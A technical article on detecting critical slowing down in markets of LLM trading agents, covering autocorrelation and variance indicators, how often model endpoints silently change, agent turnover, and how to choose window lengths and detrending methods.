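# Detecting instability when agents and model versions change faster than the estimation window

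## Early warning signals and the assumption of a steady system

An early warning signal is a change in a system's fluctuations that comes before an abrupt shift to another state, such as a clear lake turning murky or a market crashing. A tipping point, or bifurcation, is the threshold at which a system's stable state disappears or becomes unstable. Near that threshold, many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. As a result, measurements of the system swing more widely, and each one resembles the one before it more closely, which means their autocorrelation rises. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea from the physics of magnets to ecology and climate science, where researchers found rising autocorrelation in ancient climate records before major transitions.

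The same statistics might warn of instability in a population of AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as placing orders in a market. Such populations already exist. The brokerage Robinhood (2026) reported in September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for trading by AI agents since May. But every early warning indicator is calculated from a stretch of recent history and is meaningful only if the system stayed roughly the same over that stretch, which may well not be true of a population of AI agents.

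### A market that recovers ever more slowly

In an imaginary market, automated buyers and sellers trade one good, and its price is normally near 100. A rumour pushes the price down to 95. Agents that consider the good cheap start buying, and half the gap closes in about an hour and a half. Some months later, after a similar drop, closing half the gap takes seven hours, and later still it takes a day and a half. The average price stays at 100, so anyone watching only the price level would not notice the slower recovery.

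The balance between two kinds of trading changed. Bargain-hunting agents push the price back towards its usual level with strength c per unit of gap between the two. Agents that sell below the usual price and buy above it push the price further away, with strength m per unit of gap. The gap therefore closes at the net rate λ = c − m. As m grows towards c, recovery slows. At m = c the two effects cancel and the price no longer recovers, and beyond that point a small dip keeps growing.

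Simulated markets with language models contain both ingredients. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), one family of models at a time traded alongside random traders for 100 rounds, while the good's underlying value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The models traded towards the new value and moved the price there more efficiently than random traders alone. How well they did this varied with each family's sensitivity to the gap between price and value, which is roughly the c of the imaginary market. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010 and added 400 agents that sell when prices fall. These agents had a destabilising effect, deepening the crash from 9.2% to 17.3% without any attacker.

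### From the recovery rate to variance and autocorrelation

The derivation of the indicators starts from a general system with state X and a slowly changing parameter p:

dX/dt = f(X, p)

A stable state X* is a value at which f is zero and slopes downwards, so the system returns after a push in either direction. For a small deviation x = X − X*, f is approximately a straight line through zero with slope −λ, so dx/dt ≈ −λx. The deviation therefore decays approximately as exp(−λt), and 1/λ is the system's return time.

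How λ reaches zero depends on the type of bifurcation. The standard case is the fold, where a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish. A minimal example is f = r − X², which has a stable state at X = √r with λ = 2√r. As r falls to zero, λ does too, and the state disappears. Because of the square root, λ² falls along a straight line if r falls at a constant rate, as Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) point out in *From trends to optimized forecasts*.

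Real systems never sit still, so the next step adds random shocks:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here dW stands for independent Gaussian shocks and σ for their strength. Now suppose a monitor records x at a fixed interval Δ. Between two readings the old deviation shrinks by the factor exp(−λΔ), and new shocks add a random amount e that does not depend on it:

xₙ₊₁ = φxₙ + eₙ, with φ = exp(−λΔ)

This is a first-order autoregressive model. Since eₙ has no correlation with xₙ, the correlation between neighbouring readings is simply φ, the lag-1 autocorrelation.

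The variance V follows from a balance. The shocks arriving within one interval have partly decayed by its end, and together they contribute a variance of σ²(1 − φ²)/(2λ). If V is constant from reading to reading, then V = φ²V + σ²(1 − φ²)/(2λ), and solving for V gives

V = σ²/(2λ)

As λ falls to zero, φ climbs towards 1 and V grows without limit. For the imaginary market, with hourly readings and σ = 1, the numbers are:

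| Recovery rate λ (per hour) | Return time 1/λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation φ | Variance V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 50 hours | 0.98 | 25 |

Variance is less trustworthy than autocorrelation because it contains σ and autocorrelation does not. Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026) stress in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* that a rise in variance can come from stronger shocks just as well as from weaker recovery. Guides such as Global Tipping Points (2023) therefore advise looking for a rise in both indicators.

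There is some evidence that autocorrelation indicates how close a population of language-model agents is to collapse. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built communities of GPT-4o agents that work in shared factories and must consume resources every day to survive. They used prompts to suppress particular values in half the agents, and estimated the distance between each community's stable population size and the threshold below which it collapses. The lag-1 autocorrelation of population size was higher when this distance was smaller: 0.993 at 5.4 agents (benevolence suppressed), 0.989 at 11.2 (desire for power suppressed), 0.985 at 19.0 (unmodified) and 0.958 at 21.4 (tradition suppressed).

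These small differences matter because the values are close to 1. If the autoregressive model holds, 0.985 corresponds to a return time of about 66 days and 0.993 to about 142 days. The comparison is also easy for the method, because the model and the value settings stayed fixed within each condition. Zhang and colleagues compared separate communities and did not follow a single community as it lost stability.

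### The rolling window and the trend test

A monitor usually has only one record, so it has to estimate the indicators from pieces of it. The usual procedure first subtracts any slow trend from the series. It then computes the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation over a rolling window of the latest w observations, repeating the calculation each time the window moves forward by one observation. The result is a time series of each indicator. Inverting the formula for φ turns the autocorrelation into an estimate of the recovery rate, λ = −ln(φ)/Δ.

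The last step is to test whether the indicator is rising. A common measure is Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of values in the indicator series in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A series that always rises scores 1, one that always falls scores −1, and one without a trend scores around 0. Chance alone can produce a high τ, so analysts compare it with the scores of artificial series in which stability does not change.

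### What the method assumes

Du Plessis and colleagues set out four assumptions behind this procedure, which users often leave unstated:

- The system passes slowly through a bifurcation at which a stable equilibrium loses its stability.
- The noise is simple (typically white, meaning that successive shocks are independent) and weak enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.
- There are enough good data, at a high enough sampling rate, to estimate the recovery rate.
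- The system is close enough to the bifurcation for the standard simplified equation of that bifurcation to describe it, and the forcing that drives it there changes slowly and with a consistent trend.

Violating any of these assumptions can lead to missed tipping points or false alarms, and Du Plessis and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to check whether they hold.

The assumptions behind early warning signals can fail in ways that are easy to overlook, including through the choice of sampling interval and of what to measure. A market that recovers from disturbances within two minutes has practically zero autocorrelation in hourly data, and still would if recovery took three times as long. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals*, proves that a single measured variable shows the slowing down only if it reflects the part of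 the system that is losing stability and if the noise disturbs that part. For example, sellers' inventories could be close to running out of control while the price fluctuates as before.

Herrera-Marín also shows that when the instability takes the form of growing oscillations, the autocorrelation approaches the cosine of the angle the cycle covers between two readings, rather than 1. For prices that cycle once every six readings, the limit is 0.5, even as the variance grows without bound.

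The assumption of a slow passage through a bifurcation matters most, because many abrupt transitions happen in other ways. If the shocks are large, one of them can push a system out of a state that is still stable. λ then stays well above zero and there is no slowing to detect, though shocks that grow stronger over time will raise the variance, which looks like a warning. In a rate-induced transition, a stable state exists at every moment, but conditions shift it faster than the system can follow. A single external disturbance can also cause a transition with no build-up. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that none of these mechanisms produces the characteristic slowing down beforehand. All of them can occur in a system whose parts never change.

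Financial data fit this picture reasonably well. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) examined seven crashes in Bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025, trying 39 combinations of analysis settings on each. Before five of the crashes, the autocorrelation of the detrended price rose significantly in 67% to 85% of the combinations. Before the other two, it did so in only 3% and 10%, so a flat indicator is weak evidence that a market is safe. Both of those crashes followed sudden news about tariffs. Garcia Seuma's explanation is that traders repriced the market within minutes in these two, whereas the other five had built up over hours or days. This is a hypothesis that still needs a test on new crashes, because it came from the same seven events and only two of them were sudden.

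### Stationarity and the three timescales

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time. A system approaching a tipping point can't be stationary over its whole history, since its variance and autocorrelation are expected to rise. The method therefore requires approximate stationarity only within each window. Smith and colleagues state this requirement using the equation above, where λ and σ are constant within a window but may differ between windows.

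Suppose the imaginary market has its healthy recovery rate of 0.5 per hour, and halfway through a long window the agents start to value the good two standard deviations higher. Neither λ nor σ has changed, but the jump raises the variance inside the window from 1 to 2 and the measured autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.80, so the return time appears to have more than doubled. Because both indicators rise together, the usual advice to check that they agree doesn't help here.

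A change in the recovery rate λ itself causes a different problem. If λ drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in the middle of the window, the measured autocorrelation is about 0.86, which implies a return time of about six and a half hours. The market's actual return time was two hours before the change and ten hours after it.

So the method needs three timescales in a definite order:

return time 1/λ ≪ length of the window wΔ ≪ time between changes in the system

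The window has to be much longer than the return time because an estimate of recovery must average over many recoveries. It also has to be much shorter than the time between changes, or it mixes data from different systems, as in the two calculations above. If the change is gradual, the window has to be much shorter than the time over which λ and σ drift appreciably.

This order of timescales is hardest to keep near the tipping point, when the warning matters most. Herrera-Marín notes that the return time grows without limit there, which makes it harder and harder to find a window that covers enough return times but over which the parameters barely drift. In the imaginary market, a window of 200 hours covers 100 return times at first, but only four once the return time reaches 50 hours. Covering 100 again would take 5,000 hours, and the market would have to stay the same for all of that time,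 about seven months.

Climate scientists can sometimes afford this. Herrera-Marín worked with windows of 100 to 200 years on a simulated ocean circulation in which the inflow of fresh water increased steadily for 2,200 years. Nobody guarantees an AI market anything like that, and there is good reason to think that a change of model changes its stability. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, had five language-model firms sell the same good to 50 simulated consumers for up to a year of simulated days. The rules were identical in every run. With Gemini 3 Flash in charge of the firms, 87% of them went bankrupt, against 67% with GPT 5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Bankruptcy rates are not recovery rates, and there were only three runs per setting, but a gap this wide is hard to square with equal stability.)

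Turnover, the replacement of model versions or agents over time, shortens the time between changes in three ways. First, a model update can change λ and σ overnight for every agent that runs on the model. Those agents may be a large part of the market, since *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers choose between models from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Second, entry and exit change the mix of strategies even if no agent changes its behavior, as happens in Agent Bazaar whenever a bankrupt firm leaves permanently. Third, agents continuously adapt their strategies to recent results and to one another, which moves the parameters a little all the time, so even a window without updates, arrivals or departures may not cover a steady system.

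## Measuring how fast models and agents change

A monitor's window has to be much shorter than the time between changes in the population, so its designer has to estimate how often models and agents change. Providers announce some model changes with exact dates. They also make silent updates, which alter a deployed model or its serving system without notice, and outsiders have to infer these from the model's responses. Agents also join and leave the population independently of model updates.

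### Detecting a silent update from outside

An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a named model. It will usually give different answers to the same prompt, because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A single changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model has changed. To detect a change, a tester has to send a fixed set of prompts many times, repeat this later, and check whether both sets of responses could have come from the same distribution.

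*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind. The test uses 25 prompts that ask the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collects about ten completions per prompt in each of two rounds. The similarity of two completions is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If completions from the same round resemble each other more than completions from different rounds do, the distribution may have changed.

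Chance alone also produces some gap between the rounds. A permutation test estimates how much by pooling all the completions, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating the gap. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical distortion of a model about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then used it to check 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but auditing hundreds of endpoints every hour would be expensive.

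### Log probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. A response then contains several precise numbers and not just one random word. The numbers still fluctuate between identical requests, since they depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time and on which hardware, so the method needs a statistical test too:

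1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output with its log probabilities. Do this N times in each of two periods.
2. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log probability in that response, because the missing value cannot be higher.
3. For each token i, average the log probabilities over the first period (aᵢ) and over the second (bᵢ).
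4. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
5. Run a permutation test on S, shuffling whole responses between the two periods.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first period and −1.6, −0.7 and −4.3 in the second. The absolute differences are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.3, so their mean, S, is 1.1.

For continuous monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule than a p-value. At the usual 5% level, an hourly test would raise about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year. They queried each endpoint every hour and calculated S between two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values.

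The second condition is demanding because S = 1.0 means that the probabilities of the returned tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. In the laboratory, the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning (one small round of further training), but many changes of that size would not pass the field threshold. The field results are therefore best read as a rate of large changes.

### How often endpoints changed

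Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints at 10 providers for varying periods in the second half of 2025, a total of 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint observed for one year). They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint-year.

| Provider | Changes per year | Changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
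| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

These counts are small, so the rates are uncertain. If the changes were independent, 37 detections would be consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 1.2 a year, and OpenAI's zero detections with a rate of up to 0.4 a year.

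Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host because anyone can download the weights. The other three match the counts for Azure and xAI. If Azure, xAI and OpenAI served only closed models on these endpoints, the rate was about 0.3 a year for closed models and 1.1 for open ones. The closed-model rate seems the better starting point for a market such as Robinhood's, where customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, although Anthropic was not among the ten providers.

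When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So there is hardly any ground truth for checking the 37 detections. At least one was probably harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

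### Tests that use only output text

Log probability tracking works only where a provider returns log probabilities. In 2025, 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, returned them. Access has since narrowed for frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without log probabilities, according to its *Changelog*.

A comparison by Chauvin and colleagues shows that the loss is considerable. They made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise, and measured how well each method distinguished these from the originals. The score is the probability that an altered model looks more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 for a year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing scored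 0.670 for $146, and repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 for $332. Log probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of one in every 1,024 weights, whereas model equality testing did so only when half were deleted.

A newer test, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), recovers most of this sensitivity from text alone. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most probable answer. The test sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. A model then normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it alternates between two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two tokens disappears from the answers. The test scored 0.9 on a similar benchmark for $2.20 a year.

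The researchers also watched 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. This is nearly three times the rate from log probability tracking, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. They came from different endpoints and used different thresholds, and with only eight events the true rate could be as low as 1 or as high as 4.7. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, in which Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

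Border inputs also depend on the temperature setting, which providers are withdrawing. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026. A monitor for such models has to use responses at default settings. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* with five simple prompts that ask the model to pick from a set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each audit sends 250 requests and compares how often each option comes up. It costs between $0.003 and $0.048, or roughly $1 to $18 a year if run daily. They designed the method to catch resellers who replace one model with another, so its high detection rates are for whole substitutions, and it may well miss small updates.

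Longer texts offer more features to compare. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) tests whether properties such as sentiment and vocabulary variety have the same distribution in two bodies of generated text. This method needs much more output, and the paper used 2,000 fictional reviews from each OpenAI model.

### What changed, and does it matter to other agents?

None of these tests can distinguish a replaced model from a change in the hardware and software that run it. Chauvin and colleagues list this as a limitation of log probability tracking, and Miao and colleagues note that adding tools or document retrieval can produce the same discrepancy. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found large distances between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributed them to different inference software.

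A serving fault can change behaviour as much as a new model can, so the cause of a change is secondary for a stability monitor. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The monitor has to detect whether an update changed the population's recovery rate λ or shock strength σ, and a different answer to "x" is very indirect evidence of that.

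Statistical distance is only loosely linked even to a single model's performance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure behavior closer to what agents do. They offer a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks in 20 scenarios, with 50 repetitions of each.

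Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five models fixed and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider can place before a user's request. Model equality testing flagged a change of model in 10 of 15 cases, while the tool test flagged only 1. Model equality testing also flagged eight of nine commercial endpoints, and the tool test flagged two. An obvious change in a model's text may therefore not affect which tool an agent chooses.

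The tool test is therefore a useful second check, but it can't replace measuring the population. An agent could pick the same calendar program as before and still sell sooner when prices fall. Neither the text tests nor the tool test measures how agents react to one another. A detection therefore gives the monitor a date at which to look for a change in λ, but λ may change even when the tests detect nothing.

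### From one endpoint to fifty

An endpoint that changes 0.86 times a year goes 14 months between changes on average. A population that draws on 50 such endpoints, each changing independently, has 50 × 0.86 = 43 changes a year, or about one every 8.5 days. If the changes arrive at random, the probability that a window of w days contains none is exp(−w/8.5), which is 44% for a week and 3% for 30 days. In the imaginary market, the 200-hour window of hourly data, a little more than eight days, would contain no changes only about 37% of the time.

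The gap depends heavily on the provider. It shrinks to 3.3 days at the rate for Fireworks and grows to about 24 days at roughly 0.3 changes a year, the estimate for closed models.

Independence is a strong assumption, since many endpoints may run the same model or share a serving system. Suppose the 50 endpoints fall into groups that always change together, with the same number of agents on each endpoint:

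| Independent groups | Average time between changes | Share of agents affected each time | Chance of no change in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5 days | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 85 days | 20% | 70% |
| 1 | 424 days | 100% | 93% |

The average agent changes 0.86 times a year in every row. When changes are correlated, they occur in fewer, larger events, which leaves longer stretches for estimation but makes each break far more likely to alter the stability of the whole system. With 50 independent groups, a typical update affects 2% of the agents and might barely move λ, so a window with a few such updates may still be usable. If all the agents are in one group, the monitor gets over a year of steady data on average between updates, but each update makes all the earlier data out of date.

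The field data show signs that changes are correlated across endpoints. Of the 37 changes that log probability tracking found, two appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. The border-input test found changes to one DeepSeek model at two providers, shortly after a third redirected its users to a newer version. Neither study estimates how strong the correlation is in general, so a monitor should group endpoints by model and provider and count how often they change on the same day.

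### Announced releases and retirements

Announced changes are easier to count. The community-maintained *OpenAI API models* table on endoflife.date has 38 entries for models released between January and 26 November 2026. Excluding image, audio and transcription models leaves 21, released on 14 different dates, or about one date every three and a half weeks.

Model lifetimes vary widely. GPT-4 was available for more than three and a half years before its shutdown in October 2026, while GPT-5.3 Chat lasted just over five months. Anthropic models that had a 2025 date in their name and retired during 2026 lasted 12 to 14 months from that date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants, but it may retire preview models with as little as two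 weeks' notice.

Retirements are strongly correlated. OpenAI shut down nine models on 23 July 2026 and another nine on 23 October, and will shut down GPT-5, o3 and four related models on 11 December. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini follow on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends the same replacement, GPT-6 Luna, for all four. If users take that advice, agents that ran on four models will run on one, and later updates to it will affect them all at once.

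A model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives 23 August as the shutdown date on Google Cloud. A monitor therefore needs the date for the platform each agent uses.

A model can change while its name stays the same, even when the provider discloses the change. OpenAI's "chat-latest" endpoint always points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI released the endpoint in May 2026 and updated it in June, August and October. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models process images without changing their names. Sometimes the software around the model changes instead. On 30 October, OpenAI's service for hosting agents began to condense long conversation histories in the background by default. A test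 that sends "x" to the model would not detect this change, although it might affect what an agent remembers.

### Switching between models, and the agents themselves

A new model changes the population only when users move to it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three cases on OpenRouter in which use of a new model jumped at first and settled within a few weeks. Some users move late or never. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that older versions remained in use after newer ones came out. Users therefore switch gradually over the weeks after a release, and those still on the old model have to switch when it is retired.

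Users also leave models quickly. The investor Tunguz (2025) reports from OpenRouter's usage data that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz (2026) puts the share remaining in the fifth month between high single digits and about 40%, and estimates that a frontier model stays in the lead for 41 days on average.

These numbers probably overstate the turnover of working agents, because they include people who try a model once. A user who drops one model also may not have left the population, because many users keep several at a time. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users of chat assistants had two or more.

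All of these figures count users or their requests, and none of them gives the lifetime of a deployed agent. Robinhood's 150,000 accounts in about four months amount to a thousand or more arrivals a day, but that is a count of openings and leaves out closures. The operator of a market can measure both from its own records. The simplest estimate of the exit rate is

h = number of exits / total agent-days observed

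If 90 agents leave over 30 days from a population that stays near 1,000, h is 90/(1,000 × 30) = 0.003 per day. At a constant rate, the average lifetime is 1/h, or about 333 days, and 91% of the agents present at the start of a 30-day window are still there at the end. On a young platform, averaging the lifetimes of only the 90 agents that left would underestimate the average lifetime, because the longest-lived agents have not left yet.

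Counting agents can also mislead if a few of them do most of the trading. A better measure of change between two windows is the share of trading volume that moved between agents, ½ Σ |sᵢ′ − sᵢ|, where sᵢ and sᵢ′ are agent i's shares of volume in the earlier and later windows. It is 0 if every agent's share stayed the same and 1 if entirely different agents do the trading. The same formula works for model versions, provided the operator records which version each agent used for each order.

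## Choosing a window length and removing trends

The two most important settings in a rolling-window monitor are the window length and the detrending bandwidth, which is the width of the filter that separates slow drift in the price from the fluctuations around it. Using a 30-day window assumes that λ and σ barely change over those 30 days, and using a 30-day bandwidth assumes that the normal price drifts only over longer periods. In the example of 50 independent endpoints, some model changes every 8.5 days on average, so neither assumption is safe.

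### How many observations a window needs

Short windows give noisy estimates. In the first-order autoregressive model, the standard error of an estimated φ (its typical distance from the true value) is approximately

√((1 − φ²)/n)

for n observations. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations per window. With 50 observations and a true φ of 0.7, the standard error is 0.10, so estimates anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 are unremarkable. For hourly readings, that range corresponds to return times from 1.4 to 9.5 hours.

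Suppose the monitor has to notice a rise in φ from 0.7 to 0.8, which means that the return time has grown from 2.8 to 4.5 hours. It compares two separate windows of n observations each. The variances of the two estimates add up to (0.51 + 0.36)/n = 0.87/n, and the difference of 0.1 should be at least two standard errors:

0.1 = 2√(0.87/n), so n = 4 × 0.87/0.01 = 348

Each window therefore needs about 350 observations. With hourly data that takes 14.5 days, which is too long to fit in the 8.5 days between changes. If changes arrive at random, a 14.5-day window contains none only 18% of the time, and both windows are free of changes only 3% of the time. Even 350 is optimistic, because when the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the estimated difference exceeds that threshold only half the time. Detecting the rise 80% of the time takes about 700 observations per window, or 29 days.

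Lengthening the window reduces the noise in an estimate but mixes more versions of the market into it. It also delays the warning, because an estimate describes the middle of its window better than the end. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses 50-year windows on a record of sea temperatures and assigns the estimate from the window ending in 2020 to 1995.

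An expanding window, which keeps all data from the start, requires no choice of length, but it can make the indicator rise when the market has not changed. Estimates of φ from n observations are too low by about (1 + 3φ)/n on average, so the bias shrinks as data accumulate. At a constant φ of 0.7, the indicator would climb from about 0.64 at 50 observations to 0.69 at 500. An expanding window also never drops the data from retired models.

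The window length can also be chosen from the data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that compares windows of different lengths and uses bootstrap resampling (repeated random draws from the observed data) to judge whether they differ by more than chance. The method is attractive for a market with irregular updates, but its basic version resamples single observations, which suits roughly independent data and not a series with φ near 1. An approaching tipping point also changes the distribution, so the method might shorten the window just when the slowing begins.

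### When finer sampling helps

An obvious remedy is to take readings more often. Repeating the calculation above for the same two markets gives:

| Sampling interval | φ before and after | Observations per window | Window length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.06, 0.17 | 649 | 216 days |
| 4 hours | 0.24, 0.41 | 247 | 41 days |
| 1 hour | 0.70, 0.80 | 348 | 14.5 days |
| 10 minutes | 0.942, 0.963 | 1,635 | 11.4 days |
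| 1 minute | 0.994, 0.996 | 15,700 | 10.9 days |

Taking readings every hour instead of every 4 hours shortens the window by almost four weeks. Switching from hourly to one-minute readings shortens it by less than four more days and takes 45 times as many observations. No sampling rate gets the window below 10.8 days.

Once there are several readings per return time, extra ones are nearly redundant because the price hardly moves between them. An approximation from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen shows this. For closely spaced readings, the variance of the estimated φ is about 2λΔ²/T, where Δ is the sampling interval and T is the time the window covers. Since φ is then close to 1 − λΔ, dividing by Δ² gives the variance of the estimated λ as about 2λ/T, which doesn't depend on the sampling interval. The relative error of λ is therefore about √(2/(λT)). Here λT is the number of return times in the window,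 so 200 return times give an error of about 10%.

*No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) uses human balance as an example. The corrections that keep a standing person balanced take about a third of a second, so a 30-second recording covers about 90 of them, which is enough. The equipment takes 1,000 readings per second, far more than needed.

Very fine sampling can hide the signal by picking up a different, faster process. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) analysed GENIE-2, a climate model forced towards a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Annual data gave conflicting trends, probably because they reflected the atmosphere's quick fluctuations, but autocorrelation rose under nearly all settings when the data were averaged into five-year blocks. Minute-by-minute prices may have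 the same problem if they mostly reflect how the exchange matches orders.

With fine sampling, the window needed to tell a recovery rate λ₀ from a lower one λ₁ by two standard errors is

T = 8(λ₀ + λ₁)/(λ₀ − λ₁)²

If the recovery rate halves, T is 48 times the original return time. If it falls to a fifth, T is 15 times the original return time, although the formula is rough for such a short window. In a market with a return time of 2.8 hours, these windows are 5.6 days and less than two days. So when turnover is fast, a monitor can still detect a large loss of stability, but not the early part of the decline, when detection would have given the most warning.

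Variance often needs less data than autocorrelation, but only while σ stays constant. In the ocean study, a 50-year window could reveal the rise in variance at a point where autocorrelation needed about 75 years.

### Slow systems and fast drivers

A window has to cover enough return times, so a system that recovers slowly even when healthy is hard to monitor. Van der Bolt and colleagues tested this with four simple ecological models, including an overharvested resource that they pushed steadily past its tipping point. They slowed the whole system by various factors, ran each version 100 times, and analysed the last 2,500 points before the transition. Autocorrelation and standard deviation each rose significantly in around 90% or more of runs at full speed, but in only about 40% at a fifth of that speed.

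Increasing the harvesting pressure faster instead had a similar effect. Both indicators rose significantly in every run at the slowest rate of change, but in only 60% to 68% of runs when the pressure grew eight times as fast. The shorter record explained part of this drop, but the rises were still harder to detect when the researchers held the number of data points fixed.

These simulations are an easier case than an agent market in one respect, because the system's rules never changed. They suggest that a turnover rate low enough to allow monitoring of a market of minute-by-minute traders may be too high for monitoring a market of agents that rebalance once a week.

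### What each detrending method assumes

Detrending matters because a trend makes a series appear to have more memory than it does. If the normal price drifts upwards by three standard deviations over a window, the drift alone raises the measured φ from 0.61 to 0.78 and the apparent return time from two hours to four. A regression can estimate the trend and the recovery rate together, but most studies subtract the trend first, in one of four ways.

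**Linear detrending** subtracts a straight line from each window, which assumes that the normal price changes at a constant rate within it. Lenton and colleagues recommend it only for small or medium windows, because a straight line fits a long, irregular drift badly.

**A Gaussian kernel** estimates the trend at each moment as a weighted average of nearby observations, with weights that fall off along a bell curve. It can follow any smooth drift, provided the drift is slow and the fluctuations of interest are fast compared with the bandwidth. The usual version also averages over later observations, which a live monitor doesn't have. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) therefore uses a simple average of past values, which a disease surveillance system could run.

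**Local regression** fits a line or curve to the data near each point in time. It makes the same assumption about speeds as the kernel, but follows a slope better at the end of the record, which matters most for monitoring.

**Differencing** replaces each observation with its change since the previous one. It removes any linear trend, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise against it because it distorts the autocorrelation. For a first-order autoregressive series with coefficient φ, the differences have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −(1 − φ)/2, so when φ rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the autocorrelation of the differences rises only from −0.15 to −0.10. Differencing also removes most of the variance signal. When the return time of the imaginary market grows from 2 to 50 hours, the variance of the price rises from 1 to 25, but the variance of its hourly changes rises only from 0.79 to 0.99.

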